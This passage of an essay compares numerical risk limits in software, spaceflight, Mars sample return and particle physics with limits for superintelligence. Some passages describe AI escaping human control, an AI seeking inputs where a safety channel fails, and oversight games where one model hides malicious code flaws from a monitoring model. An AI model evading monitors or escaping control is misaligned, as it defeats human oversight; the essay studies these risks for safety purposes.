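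Evidence for the probabilities is also scarce. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience estimating the chance of imperfection, and that they chose a deliberately cautious value of 1 in 100. Rushby (2014) proposed experiments to test the theory behind such claims. Counting failures wouldn't be enough, because the best safety-critical software should hardly ever fail.

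Past products can't supply clean data either, since a program that has run for years without trouble may still contain a fault that nothing has triggered. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating such programs as nearly free of faults, with a very small chance of failure instead of none. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, likewise replace the perfect channel with a "quasi-perfect" one. Allowing for a small chance of failure makes the claim easier to defend, but the risk is no longer guaranteed to stop growing at q.

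Some engineers reject probabilities for design errors and think that demanding them encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about which methods make software safer are already disagreeing about probabilities. They count it as a benefit of the method if calculating the probabilities shows that nobody has good grounds for confidence in a system before it goes into use.

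Claims of perfection are most believable for very simple programs, such as Bertolino and Strigini's example of a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a threshold. They would also consider a claim that a program is free of one specific kind of failure, if a formal proof rules that failure out. A general AI system seems to fit neither case. It does far too many things to count as simple, and if Russell is right that nobody can fully define "safe" for it, nobody can state what a safety proof would have to prove.

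A simple shut-off around the AI system is a better candidate for channel B. However, an AI system working against its operators could look for the demands on which channel A fails. A's failure rate on ordinary demands would then mean little, and in the worst case the bound would rise to the probability that B is imperfect. The claim about B would still hold, because no choice of demand can defeat a channel that never fails. But B would have to recognise when to cut the power, and recognising that a superintelligence has become dangerous is much harder than comparing a sensor reading with a threshold.

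## Risk limits for single space missions

Space agencies and regulators set some of their risk limits per mission, as a plain probability like a safety system's probability of failure on demand. The strictness of these limits depends greatly on whether they protect the crew or people who never agreed to take part.

### What NASA believed about the Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA employees' estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

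The Shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two of those flights destroyed the vehicle and killed the crew. Johnson (2012), in *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, traces the second loss, of Columbia in 2003, to debris that damaged the heat shield on the way up. If the risk of loss were 1 in 100 per flight, the expected number of losses over 135 flights would be 1.35, and the chance of two or more would be 39 per cent. If the risk were 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more would be about one in a million.

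That test is slightly unfair to the managers, since the loss of Challenger prompted the scrutiny of their estimate. But even for just the 110 flights after Challenger, their figure gives a chance of about 1 in 900 of losing another Shuttle.

The managers arrived at their number without counting failures. A 1985 NASA document argued that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The launch range's safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. With special care, engineers might get below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable at the time. Each Shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

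Managers also treated past flights as proof of safety. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the solid rockets, and on an earlier flight hot gas had eroded one ring to a third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all. A crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge would likewise mean the design had failed, even if the bridge was still standing.

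The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that record can't rule out a risk of losing the crew as high as about 12 per cent per flight.

### Why the first flights were the most dangerous

NASA later re-estimated the risk of the early shuttle flights, using what it had learned in thirty years of flying. According to collectSPACE, the new estimate of the chance of a catastrophic accident was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that NASA had since cut the risk by almost a factor of ten, which would put it at about 1 in 90 for the last shuttle flights.

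These early figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, but only one happened. If the figures were right, the chance of one loss or none would be 25 per cent, so the estimate is consistent with the record. It may still be somewhat too high, because analysts who already know which parts failed can easily overestimate how likely those failures were.

A new design contains errors that nobody has found yet, and the first users are exposed to all of them. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures of the Shuttle's main engines in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half of that time and 3 in the second. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the failure rate fell from about 1 in 19 per mission to 1 in 83. The average over the whole period, 1 in 31, is too low for the first half and too high for the second.

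The Shuttle program had two losses in 135 flights, an average of 1 in 68. If the first flight had a 1 in 9 chance of disaster, its crew faced more than seven times the average risk. Someone planning a long series of flights can reasonably use the average, but the first-flight figure is the relevant one for a superintelligence whose first failure would be final.

Flying more often didn't by itself make the Shuttle safer. Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps and hardly at all over the first 25 flights, because NASA hadn't dealt with the main causes of that risk. The big reductions followed disasters such as Challenger and Columbia, which made those causes obvious. At times the risk rose, for example when engineers gave up some safety margin for better performance.

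Engineers can find many errors before anyone flies. Feynman writes that manufacturers usually develop aircraft engines by testing the materials first, then single parts such as bearings, and only then the complete engine, so they find most of the serious problems early. NASA instead had the Shuttle's engine designed and assembled all at once. When turbine blades cracked, engineers had to run whole engines to find out why, and even a simple repair could require a redesign. Testing parts carefully would also help with a one-time launch, as long as the dangerous errors are in the parts and not in how the finished system behaves.

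### Crews and bystanders

NASA later hired private companies to fly astronauts to the International Space Station and required them to keep the chance of losing the crew to at most 1 in 270 per mission. That limit is about 370 times the risk its managers had once claimed for the Shuttle.

The limits for everyone else are far stricter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, the American rule for commercial launches, permits a launch only if each member of the public has at most a one-in-a-million risk of becoming a casualty, which includes serious injury as well as death. The expected number of casualties among the public as a whole must not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch. The same limits apply separately to a return to Earth from orbit.

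Consent explains much of the gap between 1 in 270 and 1 in a million. Astronauts volunteer, know the danger and want what the mission offers, while someone living under the flight path may not know about the launch. The rule also sets an intermediate limit of 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit for the general public, for people who work at the launch site on other operations.

A crew member who accepts a risk of 1 in 100,000 has not consented to a risk of 1 in 9, so meaningful consent requires knowing the real risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that in 1981 NASA assured Americans that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747. Feynman thought such claims encouraged ordinary citizens to fly in a dangerous machine. In a passage quoted in Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, he wrote that astronauts, "like test pilots,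 should know their risks".

Crew risk limits are looser than public ones partly because astronauts consent to the risk, and partly because nobody knows how to build a much safer rocket. A rocket that fails once in a hundred launches can still meet the public limit, because its operator can launch it over the sea and destroy it if it goes off course. Those measures can't protect an astronaut on board. If a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be no safe distance for anyone.

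A further requirement covers failures that could hurt many people outside the areas the operator controls. The operator can meet it by being able to abort the flight. Or it can show that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 1 expected casualty in 1,000, assuming that the failure has already happened. That option ignores how likely a failure is and limits only how bad it can be. (A third option is to demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough.)

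The public limits are stated per launch, but people chose them with many launches in mind. In 2014 the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommended the same two numbers. It wanted limits that would lead to no expected public casualties for many years and keep the yearly risk to people on the ground below the risk from ordinary aviation. The more often rockets fly, the shorter that casualty-free period is. If every launch were exactly at the limit, 200 launches a year would lead to one expected casualty every 50 years, and 2,000 a year would lead to one every five.

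Two limits in the same regulation differ by a factor of 80 million when applied to extinction, which the rules were not written to address. If a launch could kill all eight billion people, the limit on expected casualties would allow a one in 80 trillion chance of that happening. The limit on individual risk would allow a one in a million chance, since each person's risk of dying would equal the risk of extinction.

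### Samples from Mars

People on Earth also have no say in whether a spacecraft brings back rocks from Mars. Mars may have no life, and most scientists doubt that a Martian microbe could do much damage here. But if one did spread, there might be no way to remove it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges countries to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial material, and the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains guidelines for meeting that obligation.

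The European Space Agency (ESA) expresses this duty as a numerical limit. Stoll (2026), in *2025 ESF MSR study*, quotes the requirement that the probability of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle at least 0.01 micrometres across be at most one in a million during the first 100 years after launch from Mars. A particle 0.01 micrometres across is smaller than any known virus.

This requirement is close to a one-time limit, although it covers only 100 years. Dividing the limit evenly over that period gives one in 100 million per year, the same number Russell proposed for human extinction. The requirement doesn't say how to divide the risk between years, and an even split is unrealistic because much of the danger comes at landing and while people handle the samples.

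The one-in-a-million limit is older than the requirement. The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), a study commissioned by ESA, traces the limit to a 1999 letter by John Rummel, who was responsible for planetary protection at NASA. The letter applied it to particles of 0.2 micrometres or more. Biologists have since found smaller microbes, and virus-like particles that carry genes from one microbe to another, so the study group lowered the minimum particle size to 0.01 micrometres and kept the probability the same. Rummel was a member of the group, so the group's support for his number wasn't entirely independent.

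### Why the limit applies to the release

To cause serious harm, a Martian microbe would have to exist, be in the sample and escape. It would then have to survive on Earth, multiply, spread, and either cause disease or crowd out other species. Engineers can use the spacecraft's design to estimate the chance of a release. The European Science Foundation saw no way to calculate the probability of the other steps, because nobody has observed Martian life.

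The limit covers only the step that engineers can control. The European Science Foundation calls it a "reduction factor" on an unknown risk and says it isn't a level of acceptable risk. If a release would have a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, the overall risk under the limit is at most one in a billion. Even if a release were certain to cause a disaster, the risk would be at most one in a million.

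The group gives the example of Ulysses, a plutonium-powered probe that NASA launched in 1990. A safety review calculated that a plutonium release would raise a person's lifetime risk of cancer by at most 1.5 in a million. The chance of a release was less than 1 in 100,000, which reduced the overall risk to about 1.5 in 100 billion. Doctors and physicists could estimate both the harm from a release and its probability for Ulysses, but only the probability is available for Mars.

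This approach might suit superintelligence, because a regulator could limit the probability of losing control without settling arguments about whether extinction would follow. But engineers can estimate the chance that a container of rocks leaks partly because the rocks are passive, whereas a superintelligence might try to escape.

### How the group justified one in a million

The European Science Foundation acknowledges that the basis for the one-in-a-million limit is weak. Rummel's letter started from a level that governments and the public already widely accepted, and that was strict enough to show how safety requirements would affect the mission's design and cost. The study group then looked at how other regulators use the figure. It traced the figure to a 1973 American notice, which treated risks that small as "essentially zero", and reported that a justification was almost impossible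 to find.

The one in a million limit also applies to different risks in different rules. American food regulators apply it to the risk of cancer over a lifetime, while British safety regulators apply it to the risk of death in a year. Hospitals and drug companies apply it to the chance that a sterilised item still carries a live microbe. The American public health agency has called that level strictly arbitrary. The group's comparison of limits from several industries put a figure per flight hour on the same chart as figures per year and per item.

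Convention is a weak argument for a number, but the alternatives also had problems. The group considered four versions of the precautionary principle. The strictest would prohibit the mission unless its supporters showed that it posed no appreciable risk. Nobody can show that, so the mission would be cancelled. Russell's demand that AI developers prove their systems safe before launching them has the same structure. The group chose a version that requires the best available technology at reasonable cost, and added the one in a million limit as a backstop. If existing technology can't meet the limit, the mission has to wait until better technology is developed.

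A newer review for ESA, which Stoll summarises, kept the requirement but called one in a million "a practical convention". It suggested that people may see acceptable risk differently after recent pandemics and recommended studying public opinion. It also concluded that the rocks ESA and NASA planned to bring back were less risky than material from deeper underground, but that this didn't justify relaxing the precautions.

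The review adds that a confirmed sign of life on Mars would require re-evaluating the probability framework immediately. Such a discovery would matter because people accept a one in a million chance of release partly on the assumption that a release would probably be harmless. Many of those who worry about superintelligence assume that a loss of control would probably be harmful, so they would have reason to want a stricter limit.

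### Showing that a mission complies

No sensor is reliable enough to confirm that a returning spacecraft meets the limit, so engineers have to calculate the risk from the chances of individual failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a container's seal fails 1 time in 1,000 and a leak detector misses a bad seal 1 time in 100. The chance of an undetected leak is then 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit. The design would need another barrier that fails at most 1 time in 10, and the failures would have to be independent.

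Even then, that one route would use up the entire allowance, which is a total for all routes. Martian dust might stick to the outside of the spacecraft, a tiny meteoroid might pierce the container on the way home, or the capsule might break on landing. Designers can deal with some routes by sealing anything that touched Mars inside a clean outer container, or by sterilising exposed surfaces. NASA had a team examine whether ultraviolet light could sterilise the outside of the sample container.

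COSPAR's guidelines also require approval before launch from Earth, again before the spacecraft leaves Mars, and again before it commits to entering the Earth's atmosphere. The mission can still stop at the last approval if the seal looks doubtful. ESA's *Planetary Protection* describes a separate panel that reviews the safety of re-entry, chaired by the head of the agency's independent safety office.

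After landing, the samples go to a laboratory built for the most dangerous pathogens and stay contained until scientists have sterilised them or tested them for hazards. *Mars Sample Return Campaign* (Cowing, 2026) reports on a proposed procedure for this testing. The European Science Foundation thought a release would most likely result from a mistake or a deliberate act after the samples reached the laboratory. Its study group had no mandate to consider human factors, so its reliability argument is least useful for the step where it thought a release was most likely.

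### The American and Chinese missions

NASA's rover Perseverance has already collected samples on Mars, but it is unclear when, or whether, a spacecraft will fetch them (David, 2026, *China on track to launch Mars sample-return mission in 2028*).

China may therefore be the first to bring back samples from Mars. Its Tianwen-3 mission is due to launch on two rockets around 2028 and return at least 500 grams of material around 2031. In March 2026 the chief designer said work on the flight model would begin within the year, according to China Daily's *China's Mars sample return mission to start flight model development in 2026* (2026). According to David, by September the probe had entered the prototype phase and China planned to choose a landing site by the end of the year. China also plans to build a laboratory in Hefei to open the samples and assess their biological risk.

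Chinese officials say they will follow COSPAR's guidelines. *China's Mars Sample Return Mission* (2026), a presentation by the Lunar Exploration and Space Engineering Center, puts Tianwen-3 in the strictest category, which requires containment, and says the mission has its own planetary protection specification. The presentation gives no maximum probability of release. ESA's limit applies only to ESA's missions, although a microbe from any country's spacecraft could spread worldwide.

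## The first atomic test and particle colliders

Before the first atomic bomb test, and before two particle colliders started up, physicists considered whether a single experiment might kill everyone on Earth. These are the closest precedents for launching a superintelligence. Each time, the people in charge decided the risk was low enough, but they hadn't publicly agreed beforehand how low it had to be.

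### Igniting the atmosphere

The Trinity test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Physicists working on the bomb had worried that its heat might start nuclear fusion in the air or the oceans. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding air hot enough to fuse as well, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

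Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument against atmospheric ignition in a report dated 1946, the year after the test. Physicists had done the main calculations before the test. A fusion reaction keeps going only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Extremely hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons give off radiation. Konopinski and his colleagues calculated that this loss would exceed the energy gained from nitrogen fusion at any temperature, so the reaction would die out.

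The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent finds their analysis convincing. But he points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that it doesn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe or include any result from which one could be derived. The report mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than the analysis allowed. It also recommends further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

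The well-known figure of three in a million comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 with Arthur Compton, a physicist who had helped lead the bomb project. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the test if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than that, and the calculated chance was slightly less.

Kent doesn't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe didn't think the analysis allowed any meaningful statement about probabilities, since no plausible process could create the conditions for ignition. Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he did give the figure,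 and that he really thought a risk of about three in a million was just bearable for the sake of getting the bomb during the war.

Compton's limit is a total probability, with no unit of time, so it is directly comparable with estimates of the risk from superintelligence. A 10 per cent risk is about 33,000 times Compton's limit. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths, which Compton could weigh against a war that had killed tens of millions.

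### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines the "Compton constant", named after this story, as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-author of the paper, called on the companies building superintelligence to calculate it, saying that it isn't enough for them to feel good about their systems. PC Gamer reports that he wants several companies to agree on a common method, which he thinks would create political pressure to act on the results.

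Accounts of Compton's figure differ. Engels and colleagues call the Compton story apocryphal and give his figure as three in 100,000. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a saved copy of a Guardian report on Tegmark's proposal, gives it as one in three million. The first is 90 times the second, and neither matches Kent's three in a million.

As a first step towards calculating the constant, Engels and colleagues had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to get something past a "Guard". In one game, Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a computer program and Guard inspects the code. The researchers measured how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability. They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do if each model that passed inspection helped to inspect a stronger one.

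They measured general ability on the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. With that gap between the first overseer and the final system, the best chain would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debating game, where guessing gives 50 per cent. In the other three games it would succeed 9 to 14 per cent of the time. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark puts the chance of highly advanced AI threatening humanity at 90 per cent, which is close to the failure rate in those three games.

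Engels and colleagues don't claim to have measured the constant. The models were only acting out an escape as instructed, which is quite different from escaping. The researchers think more realistic games could eventually give a usable estimate. For now, they report no consensus among experts. Among prominent AI researchers, Yann LeCun considers the risk negligible, while Geoffrey Hinton thinks loss of control is the default outcome.

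Bethe's objection to Compton's figure also applies to the new constant, because no one can yet calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence from its design. The word "constant" is also misleading, because the risk from a superintelligence depends on what a company builds and which safeguards it uses, whereas whether a bomb can ignite the air is a fixed fact of physics. Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that strict numerical limits would tempt companies to produce low estimates. If companies agreed on a method, it would be harder for any one of them to do this, though they might all still prefer a method that gave low numbers.

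Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if the same risk recurs at regular intervals. The chance of still being in control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the constant. At 10 per cent a year, that chance falls to one half after 6.6 years. At three in a million a year, it takes about 231,000 years. The formula applies only if the rounds are independent, so it would be wrong for a hidden flaw that is either present from the start or absent.

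### Counting nature's collisions

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was designed to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how people asked in 1999, shortly before the collider started up, whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that this wasn't credible, but added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of producing strangelets.

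Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks, a kind of particle that ordinary atoms lack. A negatively charged strangelet would attract atomic nuclei, absorb them and grow. In the worst case it would convert the whole Earth into strange matter.

Wilczek and three other physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, reviewed the danger for the laboratory. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* lists four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to be dangerous, a collision would have to be able to make one, and its charge would have to be negative. They considered each condition unlikely. Using generous assumptions, they put the chance of making one kind of negatively charged strangelet during RHIC's planned ten years at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

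Two other physicists, Glashow and Wilson, described the danger as a similar chain of unlikely conditions. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes them as writing that if all the conditions held, "there just might be a problem". But they didn't think repeating the word "unlikely" could calm fears of total disaster, so physicists wanted evidence that didn't depend on theory alone.

Physicists used cosmic rays to put a limit on the risk of a collider disaster. These fast particles from space have been colliding with planets, stars and each other for billions of years. Suppose N collisions like those in a collider have occurred in nature, and none has caused a disaster. The chance of disaster per collision is then probably no more than about 1 in N, so an experiment with n collisions has a total risk of at most about n ÷ N. This argument expresses the risk of a new experiment as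 a rate, with collisions as the exposure.

The review applied it to the fear that a collision might push empty space into a lower-energy state. Such a change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If it had happened anywhere close enough to affect the Earth, nobody would be here. RHIC was expected to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, and nature has produced about 10⁴⁷ comparable ones:

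2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

The same argument came up before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started running at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the LHC's entire programme of collisions 100,000 times on Earth, a billion times on the Sun and 10³¹ times in the visible universe.

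If we apply the 3 ÷ n rule from software tests to those totals, the Earth's survival alone would show only that the risk from the LHC was below about 3 in 100,000. Including the Sun lowers the bound to 3 in a billion, and including all visible stars lowers it to about 3 in 10³¹. Nearly all the argument's strength therefore depends on distant objects being comparable to the Earth in the ways that matter.

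### Weak points in the argument

One difference is speed. When a cosmic ray hits a planet, anything it creates keeps moving very fast, so a black hole, for example, might pass straight through. A collider makes two beams meet head-on, so the products may be slow enough for the Earth to capture.

Ellis and colleagues answer that a black hole with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth or the Sun even if it started fast. A neutral one might not. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they would stop neutral black holes too, and astronomers still see such stars. (The review also expects tiny black holes to evaporate almost at once.)

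Strangelets are harder to rule out, because fast ones might break up while slowing down on the Moon. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, whose study also supported RHIC's safety, therefore looked at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per thousand years in each galaxy, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare.

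That argument also has a gap. If strangelets decayed quickly enough, those made in space would disappear before reaching a star, but one made at RHIC might still reach ordinary matter. Jaffe and colleagues thought the assumptions needed to avoid these limits were far-fetched, and they relied mainly on theory. They remarked that no limit is possible if people allow arbitrarily bad physics. A critic could reply that if they use theory to rule out bad physics, they have to say how reliable the theory is.

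A different problem affects all evidence from survival, because observers can exist only in places that have escaped destruction (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*). Even if cosmic disasters typically sterilised a neighbourhood like ours every 10,000 years, anyone asking about the risk would be living on a planet that had happened to escape. The same objection could apply to Ord's argument from 2,000 centuries of human survival.

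Other planets and stars provide better evidence, as long as their destruction wouldn't have killed us too. A change in empty space is an exception because it would reach observers at the same moment as its light, so Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such natural disasters happen less than once in a billion years. They assumed that accelerators are at least a thousand times less likely than nature to cause one, and so put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year.

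Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, found an error in their argument. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate once they exist, and observers are equally likely to evolve on early and late planets, then the Earth's formation date gives no information about that rate. The date is informative only if the disasters also prevent planets from forming, which a change in empty space might do but asteroids can't. In the longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the date mainly for changes in empty space. Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand, because under pessimistic assumptions the review of RHIC supports only a factor of ten. That would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

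Nobody can make the cosmic-ray argument for superintelligence, because there are no natural events comparable to its creation that we could count. Tegmark and Bostrom say their bounds don't generally cover disasters that become possible only with new technology. The nearest equivalent would be a record of superintelligences built by other civilisations, but nobody knows whether any have been built.

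Researchers also can't yet do a calculation for superintelligence like the one about the atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could compare the energy that hot air gains with the energy it loses because physicists understood both processes well. Researchers have no comparable theory for predicting from an AI system's design whether people will be able to control it once it is more capable than they are.

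### Kent's stricter limit

Dar and his colleagues put the chance of a strangelet destroying the Earth during RHIC's planned ten years of operation below 1 in 50 million. The first version of the Brookhaven review gave several upper bounds, the weakest being 1 in 10,000, and claimed that even this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers removed such reassurances and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. They also refined their calculations, which lowered the weakest bound to 1 in 100,000.

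As Kent understands it, the American government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for a new approval, and in 2003 its website still directed readers to the old paper. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the press had lost interest by then.

Dar and his colleagues also wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Their upper bound on the risk of catastrophe is equivalent to one in 500 million per year. If the true risk were that high, the chance of a catastrophe over 500 million years would be 63 per cent. They had shown only that a disaster early in that period was unlikely.

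The review's bounds were also weaker than they looked. Kent noted in 2015 that they allow for a rate at which cosmic rays would, on average, have produced one dangerous strangelet on the Moon by now. At that rate, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving, so its survival is poor evidence against a risk of that size. Bounds set at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would be about three times as high.

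Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero, since an upper bound is not an estimate. But he argued that anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk equaled it. With six billion people alive at the time, a risk of 1 in 50 million meant 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 meant 60,000. He was confident that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

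De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent defends the calculation by arguing that people are normally averse to large risks. They buy insurance, for instance, although on average it costs them money. He concludes that a small chance of killing everyone should count as at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people.

To derive a limit of his own, Kent started from British rules on the disposal of nuclear waste. By his reading, it was unacceptable to run a risk above one in a million per year of an accident that would kill about five people. Killing six billion people is roughly a billion times worse, so a proportional limit is:

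1 in a million per year ÷ 1 billion = 10⁻¹⁵ per year

He thinks the acceptable risk should be well below that, because the calculation ignores people's aversion to large risks and gives no value to future generations. If the Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for 100 years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. Counting those lives makes the loss about ten million times greater and lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year. Even his looser limit is ten million times stricter than Russell's one in 100 million per year.

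The calculation can't be more reliable than its starting point, the conventional figure of one in a million that ESA also chose for Mars samples. The limit is annual because the waste rules are annual.

Kent grants that his calculation leaves out an experiment's benefits, which might justify a risk that isn't negligible. But he says supporters would then have to argue openly that the benefits are worth the risk, and RHIC's supporters hadn't done so. He also rejects the objection that such strict limits would make progress impossible, because more theoretical work, and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on RHIC's risk a great deal.

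Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is below the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Russell's testimony uses a similar comparison. Kent rejects the test, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't justify the deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

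### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a calculated risk below Kent's limits might not be reassuring. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's safety reviewers, said in a talk that the probability of a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Physicists have never published odds for such a disaster. The chance of a mistake in reaching such a number is far greater than the number itself.

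Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for such mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The second term is the contribution from model uncertainty, the chance that the argument or calculation is itself wrong. Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument fails, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Then:

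P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the calculated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the calculated risk from one in a billion to 10⁻⁴⁰ would barely change the total, and only a better argument or an independent one would reduce it much.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of failure is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill.

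An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old from an incomplete theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They knew the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

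Dar and his colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their bound on the risk from RHIC. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is far higher than the risk it was supposed to bound. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the problem with using survival as evidence.

Ord and colleagues thought the safety case for the LHC was better because it had several layers of argument. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped in the Earth long ago. If they lose their charge as well, the survival of dense stars shows that they are harmless or grow very slowly. Together, these layers reduce the risk as long as the same mistake doesn't affect all of them.

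Even so, Ord and colleagues didn't think this settled the matter. Suppose the world would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the LHC, and its safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. For the risk to be acceptable, the chance of disaster if the safety case was wrong would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and nobody had given a reason to think it was. The LHC started up in 2008 anyway and has done no harm, but we would expect that whether the risk was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.

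The hardest quantity to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. For a collider it may well be tiny, because a mistake in a safety paper doesn't make a black hole any more likely. Ord and colleagues use a similar point to explain why their formula doesn't imply that people should never drop a pencil. Nobody knows of a way that dropping one could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

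Many researchers think they know how superintelligence could cause a disaster, so the probability of disaster if a safety argument is wrong should be much higher. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 100 million, but reviewers think the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that the risk is 10 per cent if it is wrong. The total risk is then about 1 in 10,000. To keep the risk from a wrong argument to 1 in 100 million, the chance of the argument being wrong could be at most 1 in 10 million, and no safety case for a new technology is likely to justify that much confidence.

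The formula makes much less difference to estimates that are already high, and it can lower them. If Tegmark's estimate of 90 per cent came from an argument with an even chance of being wrong, and the risk would otherwise be 10 per cent, the total risk would be 50 per cent.

Independent critics can make it less likely that an error goes unnoticed. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommended a second team to look for flaws in the safety case. Ord and colleagues suggest the same. This advice applies to AI more easily than the cosmic-ray argument does, because it requires neither a natural record nor a complete theory.

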